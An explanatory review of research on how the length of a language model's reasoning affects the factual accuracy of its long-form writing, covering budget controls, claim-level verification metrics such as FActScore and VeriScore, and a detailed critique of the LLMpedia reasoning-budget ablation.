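# How the reasoning budget of a language model affects the accuracy of what it writes

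## What is a reasoning budget, and how is a text checked claim by claim?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, most leading developers have sold reasoning models, which write out working before they answer. In this working, a model may restate the question, try an approach, correct a mistake and start again. The tokens in the working are called reasoning tokens, and together they make up the reasoning trace.

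Longer reasoning traces have brought large gains in mathematics and programming. Their effect on a biography or an encyclopedia article is less obvious, because the difficulty there is mostly in knowing the facts, and a model working from memory can't look anything up. To test the effect, researchers have to make a model reason for longer or shorter and then score a page of prose that mixes true and false statements, and both steps are harder than they sound.

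### Reasoning tokens

In open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the reasoning trace is ordinary text. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) divides the output of these models into a think phase, enclosed in a pair of tags, and an answer phase after it.

Commercial providers show less of the reasoning trace. OpenAI hides it from developers but bills its tokens as output, and tells them to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response. Anthropic returns a summary or nothing, and charges for the full trace either way. In a sample response in *Steering thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, 312 of the 348 output tokens are reasoning. Google applies its limits to the raw trace of its Gemini models, not to the summary shown to the user. The length of the visible text is therefore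 a poor guide to how much a model reasoned, and an experimenter has to use the token count that the provider reports with each response.

### Three ways to set a budget

A reasoning budget is the amount of reasoning a user allows or requests. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 models and had to use three different controls to cover them all.

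The most common way to control a reasoning budget is to choose an effort level from a named scale. OpenAI's levels are none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, although few models support all of them (GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't support "none"). Anthropic's scale runs from low to max. Anthropic's default is high, while several OpenAI models default to medium, so the same word may not mean the same thing at both companies. An effort level also doesn't set a fixed number of tokens. Anthropic calls it "soft guidance", and models from both companies adapt to the task, so they may reason only briefly about an easy question even at a high setting.

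A token budget is a number, such as the 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens that Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the same kind of setting for Claude Sonnet 4, but Anthropic has since moved away from it. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*, that model doesn't support a fixed thinking budget and decides when to think, so researchers can't repeat the older Claude experiments on it in the same form. Developers can still cap the total output, but the cap covers reasoning and answer together. If the reasoning uses it up, the user pays for a response with no visible text, so OpenAI advises newcomers to leave at least 25,000 tokens of room.

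Budget forcing works on models that researchers run themselves. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *s1* as a way to intervene while the model generates. To shorten the reasoning, they insert the marker that ends the thinking phase, and the model moves on to its answer. To lengthen it, they block that marker when the model is about to produce it and append "Wait". In their example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After "Wait", it went back to the question, counted again and got three.

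Their model, s1-32B, improved from 50% to 57% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a gain of two problems out of 30. Blocking the end marker up to six times brought no further improvement, and doing it too often sent the model into loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) casts further doubt on the method. In that analysis, the score rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth, and nearly all of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning came from runs that the experimenters had cut short. Zhao and colleagues used "Wait" for their Qwen3 and distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, so an erratic curve for those models may be partly due to the method.

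### Requested length and actual length

A model may not keep to the budget it is asked to use. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave two Qwen3 models school-level word problems from the GSM8K test, with a target written into the prompt, and counted the reasoning tokens over five repetitions.

| Tokens requested | Used by Qwen3-8B | Used by Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 397 |
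| 512 | 667 | 479 |
| 1,024 | 735 | 565 |

At the tightest setting, Qwen3-8B overshot the target length by 69%, and it exceeded the target on 82.5% of the problems. At the loosest setting, it stopped 28% short. Both models tended toward a length that seems to depend more on the problem than on the request. Accuracy barely changed (92.0%, 90.0% and 89.3% for the smaller model), as one would expect if the models were already doing as much work as these problems need. The result covers two related models on easy mathematics, and it is not direct evidence about effort settings or the commercial models of late 2026.

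Older experiments also found that models don't reliably keep to a limit stated in the prompt. In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-4o-mini used 258 tokens on a word problem with no limit, 86 with a limit of 50, and 157 with a limit of 10. They attribute the increase to the model returning to its usual length when it can't meet a limit. Muennighoff and colleagues found that s1-32B kept to a token limit in the prompt in only 40% of runs, compared with 100% with budget forcing. When they limited the number of steps instead, the model used more tokens in each step.

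Effort levels change the length of a model's reasoning, often by a large factor. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, and GPT-5 mini went from about 300 to 3,300 on one set of questions. A comparison of "low" with "high" should therefore include the measured token counts. Without them, a reader who sees no difference in accuracy can't tell whether the extra reasoning had no effect or there was hardly any extra reasoning.

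Very small budgets cause a different problem, because they can run out before the model answers. Verma also ran Qwen3-8B with thinking switched on and a cap of 256 tokens on the whole output. The reasoning used all 256 tokens, the average answer length was zero, and accuracy was 8.4%. Zhao and colleagues noticed a milder version in Gemini 2.5, which often couldn't finish its reasoning at the lowest budgets. Where accuracy rises steeply from a tiny budget to a moderate one, the model may simply have had enough tokens to finish its response.

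### From a page of prose to a list of claims

Claim-level verification splits a text into claims, often shorter than a sentence, and checks each one. Almost every article contains an error somewhere, so scoring a whole article as true or false would be useless. Scoring each sentence isn't much better, because one sentence can contain both true and false claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. It therefore used smaller units, and most later work has done the same. The general procedure has three steps.

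To extract the claims, a language model rewrites the text as a list of short statements that each make sense alone. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives examples of how this can go wrong. One early extractor left "his" in a claim, so a checker couldn't tell whose film credits were at issue. Another turned a description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims, one of which was that Longwood House is a place. Each such fragment counts as much as a real fact, and the trivial ones are easy to support.

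**Retrieve evidence.** The checker fetches pages that might confirm or refute each claim. Song and colleagues search Google for the claim itself and keep up to ten results. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a study of machine-written encyclopedia articles, searches only for the name of the article's subject, so that the article's wording can't bias the search toward evidence that supports it. It uses Wikipedia first, and 133 selected websites for subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover. With either method, a true statement will be judged unsupported if it appears on none of the retrieved pages.

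A judge, usually another language model, labels each claim by comparing it with the evidence. Song and colleagues count a claim as supported only if the evidence supports every part of it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" has three parts, and one wrong part refutes the whole claim. If the evidence doesn't cover some part, or is contradictory, the claim stays undecided.

People label claims fairly consistently. Three annotators working for Song and colleagues all agreed on 82% of 50 claims. Model judges are cheaper and somewhat worse. Saeed and Razniewski had a person review 99 verdicts that their judge, GPT-4.1 nano, made using evidence from Wikipedia, with 33 verdicts for each label. Agreement on supported and undecided claims was 88% to 94% across this sample and a smaller one from the web. But the reviewer put only 24 claims in the refuted class, compared with the judge's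 33. A false rate of one or two percent from such a judge could easily be too high, and small differences between two such rates deserve little weight.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Three methods, all from 2023 and 2024, supply the vocabulary for nearly everything since.

| Method | Claims it checks | Evidence | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | all | Wikipedia | supported, not supported |
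| SAFE (2024) | all that pass a relevance filter | Google Search | supported, not supported |
| VeriScore (2024) | verifiable ones only | Google Search | supported, contradicted, inconclusive (the last two merged for scoring) |

Min and colleagues built FActScore around biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Human annotation cost about $4 per biography, so the team also wrote an automatic version whose scores came within two percentage points of the human ones. ChatGPT scored 58% overall, with scores falling from 80% for the most widely covered people to 16% for the rarest. Facts near the end of a biography were also less reliable than those near the beginning. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source reimplementation, restates the method's three assumptions: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. The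 second is the hardest to accept, because a wrong cause of death lowers a biography's score no more than a wrong middle name does.

*Long-form factuality in large language models*, a 2024 paper by Jerry Wei and colleagues, introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). SAFE replaced Wikipedia with live web search, which made it possible to check text on subjects other than biography. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper, reports that SAFE originally used GPT-3.5 Turbo with Google results. SAFE also added a step that rewrites vague claims and another that discards irrelevant ones. Song and colleagues object that these steps are slow and that the second sometimes discards claims worth checking.

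VeriScore drops opinions, advice, metaphors and fiction at the start. It defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with whatever details of time and place a reader needs to identify it. The filter seems to work. VeriScore found about two verifiable claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 in short stories, and annotators preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time.

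When people checked 320 claims against search results, they found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" class in VeriScore. That simplification is reasonable for ranking models, but it matters for the question of invented detail, because an unsupported claim is far more likely to be inconclusive than contradicted. Saeed and Razniewski keep the three labels separate for this reason.

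The method is still in use. *VeriFastScore* (2025) offers a faster variant with two labels, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

### What the scores measure

Suppose a judge has labelled N claims, of which S are supported, R refuted and U undecided. Saeed and Razniewski define four measures:

- factual precision = S / (S + R)
- true rate = S / N
- false rate = R / N
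- unverifiable rate = U / N

The last three add up to 100%. Precision leaves out the undecided claims. Min and colleagues, and later Song and colleagues, instead use "precision" for supported claims divided by all claims, which is the true rate in the list above. The same text can therefore have a FActScore of 70% and a precision, as defined here, of 87.5%.

Here is such a text, about an engineer and a lighthouse that don't exist:

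> Marta Lindqvist was a Swedish engineer, born in Gävle in 1871. She studied in Stockholm and designed the granite lighthouse at Harnö, which opened in 1904. During construction she kept a diary and quarrelled with the quarry owner.

An extractor might find ten claims: Lindqvist was Swedish, she was an engineer, she was born in Gävle, she was born in 1871, she studied in Stockholm, she designed the lighthouse, the lighthouse is granite, it opened in 1904, Lindqvist kept a diary, and she quarrelled with the quarry owner. If the evidence supports the first seven, gives 1906 as the opening year, and doesn't mention the diary or the quarrel, precision is 7/8, or 87.5%. The true rate is 70%, the false rate 10% and the unverifiable rate 20%. If the labels are right, between 70% and 90% of the claims are actually true, depending on whether the diary and the quarrel were real.

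Now let the model write a longer version with five more obscure details, or a shorter one that keeps only four safe facts.

| Version | S / R / U | Precision | True rate | False rate | Unverifiable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 / 1 / 2 | 87.5% | 70.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Five details added, all undecided | 7 / 1 / 7 | 87.5% | 46.7% | 6.7% | 46.7% |
| Five added: one supported, one refuted, three undecided | 8 / 2 / 5 | 80.0% | 53.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
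| Five added, all supported | 12 / 1 / 2 | 92.3% | 80.0% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Cut to four safe facts | 4 / 0 / 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, the text has gained five statements that nobody can check. Precision is unchanged, and the false rate has fallen even though the wrong date is still there. Only the lower true rate and the higher unverifiable rate show that a smaller share of the text can be confirmed. Neither rate shows whether the new details are invented or true but obscure, and finding that out requires better evidence.

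The bottom row shows why precision alone favours a model that writes little. The true rate has the same weakness, because a model can raise it by stating fewer facts or declining the hard subjects. Min and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in their own score, FActScore, which leaves refusals out of the average.

SAFE and VeriScore answer with a measure of recall. They set a number K of supported claims that a full answer should contain, and define recall as S/K, up to a maximum of 1. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of recall and the true rate P:

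F1@K = 2 × P × recall / (P + recall)

With K set at 7, the original paragraph scores 0.82, the four safe facts score 0.73, and the version with five undecided additions scores 0.64. Real models differ in the same way. In results that HalluLens reports from the SAFE paper, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 on F1@64, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. The scores also depend a good deal on K, and GPT-4 Turbo's dropped to 66.4 at K = 178.

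Averaging can also mislead, because Saeed and Razniewski compute each measure per article and then average across articles. If one article has nine supported claims out of ten and another has one out of two, their method gives a true rate of 70%, while pooling the twelve claims gives 83%. For the same reason, the published precision may differ from the precision calculated from the published true and false rates. Their extractor also returns at most ten claims per article, so for long articles the scores cover only a sample of the text.

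### Scores for short answers

Many experiments on memory avoid these difficulties by asking questions with one short, known answer, such as a name or a date, so the grader can decide every case by comparing the response with a reference answer. Zhao and colleagues sort every response into correct, incorrect or not attempted. They report accuracy, which is the percentage of all questions answered correctly, and the hallucination ratio, which is the percentage answered incorrectly. The remaining questions are abstentions, where the model declines to answer, for example by writing "I don't know". GPT-4o mini graded the responses, and people disagreed with it on two of the 300 gradings they checked.

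The hallucination ratio is a product of two quantities that can move separately:

hallucination ratio = answer rate × error rate among attempted questions

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It answers 45 correctly and 15 incorrectly, and abstains on 40, so its accuracy is 45% and its hallucination ratio is 15%. After more reasoning, it answers 50 correctly and 30 incorrectly, and abstains on 20. Its accuracy rises to 50%, but its hallucination ratio doubles to 30%. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would show this as progress.

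## What happened when a model thought longer before writing encyclopedia articles?

LLMpedia is a collection of about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles that language models wrote from memory. GPT-5 mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, wrote about a million of them. To choose the settings before that large run, Saeed and Razniewski ran an ablation, an experiment that changes parts of a system to measure what each one contributes. Raising the reasoning budget, one of the three things they varied, lowered the accuracy scores in every comparison.

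### Writing from memory

LLMpedia starts from one article, on the American engineer Vannevar Bush. For each subject, the model first drafts section headings, then writes an article of roughly 700 words under them and marks the people, places and works it names as links. A filter removes duplicates and generic terms, and the remaining links become the subjects of new articles. A subject linked from the article on Bush is one hop from the start, a subject linked from a one-hop article is two hops away, and so on.

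The ablation tested every combination of three settings, each with two options. The first was whether the model used self-grounding, which meant writing a short fact sheet from memory before the article. The second was the prompt, which called for either ordinary links ("baseline") or links with confidence scores ("calibrated"). Links that scored below 0.75 didn't lead to new articles. The third was the reasoning budget, which was either minimal or low.

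The minimal setting still includes some reasoning, so the ablation compares a little reasoning with somewhat more. A user in *Need "reasoning: false" option for GPT-5*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, posted the error message that GPT-5 returns when a developer asks for no reasoning, and added that GPT-5 mini has the same restriction.

GPT-5 mini wrote 5,000 articles under each of the eight settings, and Saeed and Razniewski randomly sampled 500 from each. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, then extracted up to ten claims per article and compared them with the full text of the subject's Wikipedia page.

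### Results under the eight settings

| Self-grounding | Prompt | Reasoning | Precision | True rate | False rate | Unverifiable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Baseline | Minimal | 94.7% | 89.5% | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| No | Baseline | Low | 90.7% | 84.6% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| No | Calibrated | Minimal | 94.5% | 89.7% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| No | Calibrated | Low | 92.1% | 85.4% | 7.0% | 7.7% |
| Yes | Baseline | Minimal | 96.2% | 93.0% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
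| Yes | Baseline | Low | 93.9% | 89.3% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Yes | Calibrated | Minimal | 96.3% | 93.7% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Yes | Calibrated | Low | 95.3% | 92.2% | 4.3% | 3.6% |

Subtracting each minimal row from the low row below it gives the effect of the extra reasoning, in percentage points:

| Self-grounding and prompt | Precision | True rate | False rate | Unverifiable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
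| No, baseline | −4.0 | −4.9 | +3.7 | +1.3 |
| No, calibrated | −2.4 | −4.3 | +2.5 | +1.9 |
| Yes, baseline | −2.3 | −3.7 | +1.9 | +1.8 |
| Yes, calibrated | −1.0 | −1.5 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Mean | −2.4 | −3.6 | +2.3 | +1.4 |

All sixteen changes are for the worse. On average, the false rate rose from 4.0% to about 6.3%. If each article yields ten claims, that is roughly one more refuted claim in every four or five articles.

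Low effort did about half as much harm with self-grounding. It lowered precision by 3.2 points without a fact sheet and by about 1.7 points with one, and it raised the false rate by 3.1 points and 1.4 points respectively. Part of the reason could be that the false rate started lower with a fact sheet, but the proportional increase was also smaller, at about 40% compared with 69%.

Self-grounding also helped on its own, raising precision by 2.4 points averaged over the other choices, the same amount that low effort lowered it. With the baseline prompt, precision was slightly lower with a fact sheet and low effort (93.9%) than with no fact sheet and minimal effort (94.7%). Both interventions make the model generate extra text before the article, but they had opposite effects, so the amount of preparatory text can't be what matters most. A fact sheet at least consists of statements about the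 subject, whereas nobody outside OpenAI knows what the reasoning contained.

Saeed and Razniewski describe the main benefit of self-grounding as fewer unverifiable claims, which fits the results at minimal effort. At low effort, the fact sheet also cut the false rate by a substantial 2.7 points with either prompt.

The calibrated prompt changed precision by only about 0.7 points on average. Its confidence scores measure how closely a linked subject relates to the article's topic, not whether the sentence around the link is true, so there was little reason to expect them to improve factual accuracy.

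The best setting combined self-grounding, the calibrated prompt and minimal reasoning. But for the million-article run, the researchers chose the baseline prompt with minimal reasoning and no fact sheet. Precision was 1.6 points lower than with the best setting, which would have cost about a third more to run.

### Could the difference be chance?

The ablation table has no confidence intervals, but other figures from the project allow a rough estimate of the sampling error. If errors were independent, a false rate of 4.5% across 5,000 claims (500 articles with ten claims each) would have a standard error of √(0.045 × 0.955 / 5,000), or 0.3 percentage points. Errors aren't independent, because a model that confuses two people with the same name will get several facts wrong at once. In a separate comparison with Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, Saeed and Razniewski published the spread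 of false rates between articles. The variance was between 1.3 and 2.7 times what independent errors would produce.

Doubling the variance gives an estimated 95% margin of about ±1.3 points for each change in the false rate without self-grounding, and a little over ±1 point with it. By that estimate, the three larger increases are too big to be sampling noise, but the smallest, 0.9 points, could be noise. The mean increase is 2.3 points (estimated margin ±0.6). Self-grounding changed the increase in the false rate by 1.7 points (±1.2), so its effect is probably real, but the size is uncertain.

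These margins assume that every article had a Wikipedia page and yielded ten claims. They account for the choice of articles but not for variation between runs, because each setting ran once. The researchers say they used temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. But a user in another developer forum thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, reports that GPT-5 mini supports only the default temperature of 1. If the ablation ran at that temperature, a second run under the same setting could have produced noticeably different articles.

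### Did every setting cover the same subjects?

The eight settings probably didn't cover the same subjects, which may be the weakest point in the design. Saeed and Razniewski describe a "fixed random sample" with a seed of 42, but a seed picks the same subjects only if the list it draws from is the same. In LLMpedia, that list depends on the links in earlier articles. If each setting grew its own 5,000 articles, the eight settings would have produced eight different lists. The calibrated prompt, which discards low-scoring links, would have changed the list even if the articles had been identical. It is unclear from the description of the ablation whether the subjects matched.

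Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, measured how much such lists differ between runs. They had GPT-4.1 mini build a small knowledge base about ancient Babylon ten times, with the same starting point and a temperature of 0. The knowledge bases were similar in size, but the average overlap between two runs, calculated as the number of shared entities divided by the number that appear in either run, was only 0.33. Two lists of 100 names would have this overlap if they shared about 50. The average overlap was 0.41 and 0.51 for two narrower topics. Well-known entities recurred more often than obscure ones.

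The choice of subjects can change the scores a lot. In Saeed and Razniewski's comparison of three models, GPT-5 mini with the same settings had a true rate of 88.6% on subjects that all three had written about and 78.6% on a sample from its own list.

Still, the difference in subjects would have to be large to explain the whole effect. An early audit of LLMpedia found that precision fell by 1.9 points, and the true rate by 4.0, between articles two hops from Bush and articles three hops away. For subject choice alone to lower precision by 4.0 points, the low-effort articles would have to be about two hops more obscure than the minimal-effort ones. A gap that large would be hard to get with 5,000 articles, since the large run had already produced about 2,400 within two hops and more than 40,000 at the third. Subject choice could more easily explain the fall in the true rate, because one extra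 hop would account for the average drop of 3.6 points. Scoring both effort levels on the same subjects would have removed the doubt.

### When Wikipedia doesn't mention a claim

A second problem is that some false rates changed between the two versions of Saeed and Razniewski's paper. The numbers in all eight rows of the ablation are the same in both versions. But for the 1,000 LLMpedia articles in the Grokipedia comparison, the false rate against Wikipedia fell from 8.4% to 0.8%, although the articles' average length and measured similarity to Wikipedia stayed the same. Grokipedia's false rate fell from 20.3% to 1.8%.

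The likely cause is a rule in the judge's instructions, which the later version prints in full. GPT-4.1 nano may call a claim refuted only if a statement in the evidence contradicts it. For example, an article's claim that a school opened in 1920 is refuted if Wikipedia gives the year as 1850, but undecided if Wikipedia doesn't mention the year. The researchers warn that without such a rule, a judge confuses the two cases and inflates the false rate.

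They also state that these instructions produced all the results in the later version. That's hard to believe for the ablation, because a new rule that cut false rates by about 90% elsewhere would hardly have left 32 percentages unchanged to the last decimal. The later audit also found a false rate of only 0.6% at three hops from Bush, compared with 4.5% or more in the ablation without self-grounding, whose articles should be at similar distances. Most of the ablation's "refuted" claims may simply be claims that Wikipedia doesn't mention.

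If so, the published drop in precision is too large. If nine out of ten refuted claims in the table should be counted as undecided, about the proportion in the Grokipedia comparison, precision without self-grounding and with the baseline prompt would fall from 99.5% to 99.0% instead of from 94.7% to 90.7%. This is only an illustration, because nobody has published new verdicts for the ablation.

The true rate is more reliable because moving a claim from refuted to undecided doesn't affect it. It fell by 4.9, 4.3, 3.7 and 1.5 points. Even with the wide spread of true rates in the later Grokipedia comparison (a standard deviation of 29 points between articles), the estimated margin on the mean drop of 3.6 points is ±1.8. The safest reading of the ablation is therefore that Wikipedia confirmed a smaller share of the claims when GPT-5 mini reasoned more. It is less certain that more of the claims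 were false.

The human check of the judge doesn't resolve this. The reviewer agreed with only 81.8% of the "refuted" verdicts based on Wikipedia and 70% of those based on web evidence. The first figure is slightly odd, since it amounts to 27 claims, more than the reviewer's own total for that class. The verdicts also came from the million-article run, so they are weak evidence of how accurately the judge assessed the ablation.

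### Why the full encyclopedia scored only 68.4%

The setting chosen for the large run had a true rate of 89.5% in the ablation. When Saeed and Razniewski audited a random sample from the finished encyclopedia, the true rate was 68.4%. The reasoning budget was minimal both times, so it can't explain the gap. The difference in subjects can explain it, since a run of 5,000 articles ends early in the third hop, while about 96% of the subjects in the full encyclopedia are at least four hops from Bush.

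| Articles audited | Subjects with evidence | Precision | True rate | False rate | Unverifiable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hop from the start | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Three hops | 84% | 98.7% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| Six hops | 51% | 96.5% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample | 56.7% | 97.1% | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Subjects not on Wikipedia, checked on the web | 71.8% | 98.3% | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

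The first four rows use Wikipedia, and the rates cover only subjects that have a page there. A page doesn't settle every claim, presumably because pages on obscure subjects are short. As the subjects become more obscure, there is less evidence, so fewer claims are supported and more are undecided. The new rule for the judge probably contributed as well. In the earlier version of the paper, a random sample from a smaller encyclopedia had a true rate of 74.7%, a false rate of 9.8% and an unverifiable rate of 15.5%.

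If the labels are right, 68.4% is the lowest possible share of true claims in that LLMpedia sample. The share could be as high as 98.8%, depending on how many of the undecided claims are true. One article suggests that many of them are. For the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a research society, Wikipedia supported four of the ten claims and left six undecided. A search of selected websites then confirmed five of the six.

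The audit can't establish Saeed and Razniewski's further claim about the deeper hops, that "the model is not asserting more falsehoods at depth". The evidence usually won't cover a statement about an obscure person, whether it is true or false. The researchers acknowledge that the undecided claims may be rare knowledge or plausible hallucinations, and they warn that some of the encyclopedia's subjects may not exist.

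For the same reason, their comparison with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which leading models score above 90%, is loose. Exam questions have known answers, whereas a claim that Wikipedia omits could be right or wrong.

LLMpedia's *Factuality Evaluation* page lists the audited articles, which cover 2,010 subjects and 20,092 claims. Some claims were checked against both Wikipedia and the web. The page shows 17,224 supported verdicts, 15,390 undecided and 254 refuted. Because refutations are so rare, a test of the reasoning budget under the newer rule would need more than 500 articles per setting to detect a modest change in the false rate.

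### Does more reasoning add speculative detail?

Saeed and Razniewski suggest that longer reasoning traces add speculative detail. They report no analysis of the traces, and OpenAI hides GPT-5 mini's raw traces from developers, so this explanation is an inference from the scores.

If this explanation were right, low-effort articles should contain more details, or at least riskier ones. The ablation can't show whether they contain more, because the extractor stops at ten claims per article and the table doesn't give article lengths or reasoning-token counts. The extractor also has instructions to skip hedged language, at least in the later version of the paper, so it would count a guess only if the model stated it as fact.

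Riskier details should often be missing from Wikipedia, and therefore unverifiable. Taken at face value, the table only partly fits this, because the false rate rose more than the unverifiable rate. A model could raise the false rate without speculating, for example by misremembering the date of a well-documented battle. But if the judge counted missing evidence as contradiction, much of the increase would consist of details absent from Wikipedia. Some of those would be inventions, but others could be true facts that the model recalled because it had reasoned for longer, and these would still be counted as false.

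The smaller harm with self-grounding fits the speculation hypothesis fairly well, since a model working from a list of facts can fill a section with less made-up material. But the fact sheet might also limit which facts the model picks, which would reduce errors of any kind.

The prompt may be partly responsible too. It requires at least three to five links in every sentence, all of them proper nouns, and 50 to 100 different links in an article on a famous subject, which is a lot for 700 words. A model that reasons longer may include more names to meet the quota, and each additional name is another chance to attach the wrong person or institution to a fact. If so, the same extra reasoning might do no harm under a prompt that let the model leave out anything uncertain. The ablation can't test this, because both prompt styles contain the quota.

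A better test would use the same subjects and section headings for both effort levels, extract every claim, and judge the claims under the newer rule. It wouldn't need access to the traces. Under the newer instructions, the judge already labels each refuted claim by type, such as a wrong date, a wrong person or an entity that doesn't exist. A rise in invented entities would support the speculation hypothesis much better than a rise in wrong dates. Outsiders can't easily compare the articles from the eight ablation runs, because the collections open to visitors on LLMpedia in June 2026 didn't include them.

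The result also comes from a single model at its two lowest effort levels. The ablation did not include the project's two other models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, and two effort levels are too few to tell whether accuracy would keep falling or recover at medium and high effort. GPT-5 mini is no longer an obvious choice for this kind of work, since OpenAI's *GPT-5 mini* page recommends starting with GPT-6.1 Terra for most new high-volume tasks. In their September 2026 paper on the public website, Saeed and Razniewski repeat the results of the large audit but do not test newer models or other reasoning budgets.

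## Do other tests of long texts show the same effect?

Other researchers have tested larger and newer models than GPT-5 mini on biographies, legal answers and lists of references. Some found that reasoning improved accuracy, and others found that it reduced accuracy. The results differ partly because the studies compared different things.

In a budget comparison, one model runs at several effort levels, as in the LLMpedia ablation. In an on/off comparison, one model runs with and without reasoning. The trained parameters stay the same in both, so apart from chance, any difference in accuracy must come from the reasoning or from something it changes, such as the length of the text. A cross-model comparison is between a reasoning model and a different model that answers directly. The two models may also differ in training data, size and age, and the effects of those differences can't be separated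 from the effect of reasoning afterwards. Some of the most striking evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more comes from cross-model comparisons.

### Reasoning models against other models

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, compared two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ 32B, with non-reasoning models from the same developers. They used six sets of prompts that call for long answers and scored the answers with VeriScore. They call the true rate "precision".

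| Model | Reasons first | True rate | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 44.7% | 27.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | No | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ 32B | Yes | 38.3% | 27.3 |

The reasoning models had lower true rates on all six sets. QwQ gave more supported facts than Qwen 2.5, but also many more unsupported ones. On LongFact, whose questions ask for several paragraphs about an object or a concept, the averages imply about 33 unsupported claims per answer for QwQ and 12 for Qwen 2.5. DeepSeek-R1 gave fewer supported facts than DeepSeek-V3. A GPT-4o judge comparing answers for helpfulness still preferred DeepSeek-R1's 55% of the time and QwQ's 68% of the time.

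Chen and colleagues suspect that the training is the cause, because developers had mainly rewarded these models for correct mathematics and code. They trained their own small reasoning model with a reward for factual accuracy, and it had a much higher rate of true claims than the model they started from.

The same DeepSeek pair gives the opposite result on short questions. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used SimpleQA and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions with short answers. DeepSeek-R1 answered 28.5% of SimpleQA correctly, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3, and 79.0% of TriviaQA, compared with 76.8%. A short question fixes how much a model has to write, while a long answer can include more or fewer details that might be wrong. The measures also differ, because accuracy doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions.

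Yao and colleagues found that whether reasoning models did better or worse than their non-reasoning counterparts depended on their training. The four reasoning models that had both fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for correct answers, did better on both tests. Models with only one of the two stages mostly did worse, sometimes by a lot. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning, scored 15.5% on TriviaQA, while the model it was built from scored 45.4%. So large a drop probably reflects damage to the model more than the effect of thinking before answering.

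### Why GPT-5 thinking and GPT-5 main are not a clean pair

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives claim-level results for long answers on LongFact and on the biography prompts from FActScore. An earlier OpenAI reasoning model, o3, listed the factual claims in each answer, then checked them in batches of ten with a browsing tool and marked each one true, false or unsure. The table gives the error rates, as percentages of claims.

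| Model | Reasons first | Concepts | Objects | Biographies | Concepts, browsing | Objects, browsing | Biographies, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | Yes | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | Yes | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 thinking nano | Yes | 0.9 | 3.1 | 7.8 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| o3 | Yes | 5.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
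| o4-mini | Yes | 2.3 | 9.6 | 37.7 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 main | No | 0.8 | 1.3 | 6.9 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.6 | – | – | – |

These values are read from two bar charts. For the reasoning models, a table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives similar figures, such as 23.5% for o3 and 38.7% for o4-mini on biographies, which confirms the reading. Only the order of the chart's legend shows which row belongs to GPT-5 main and which to GPT-4o, but swapping them would not change the argument that follows.

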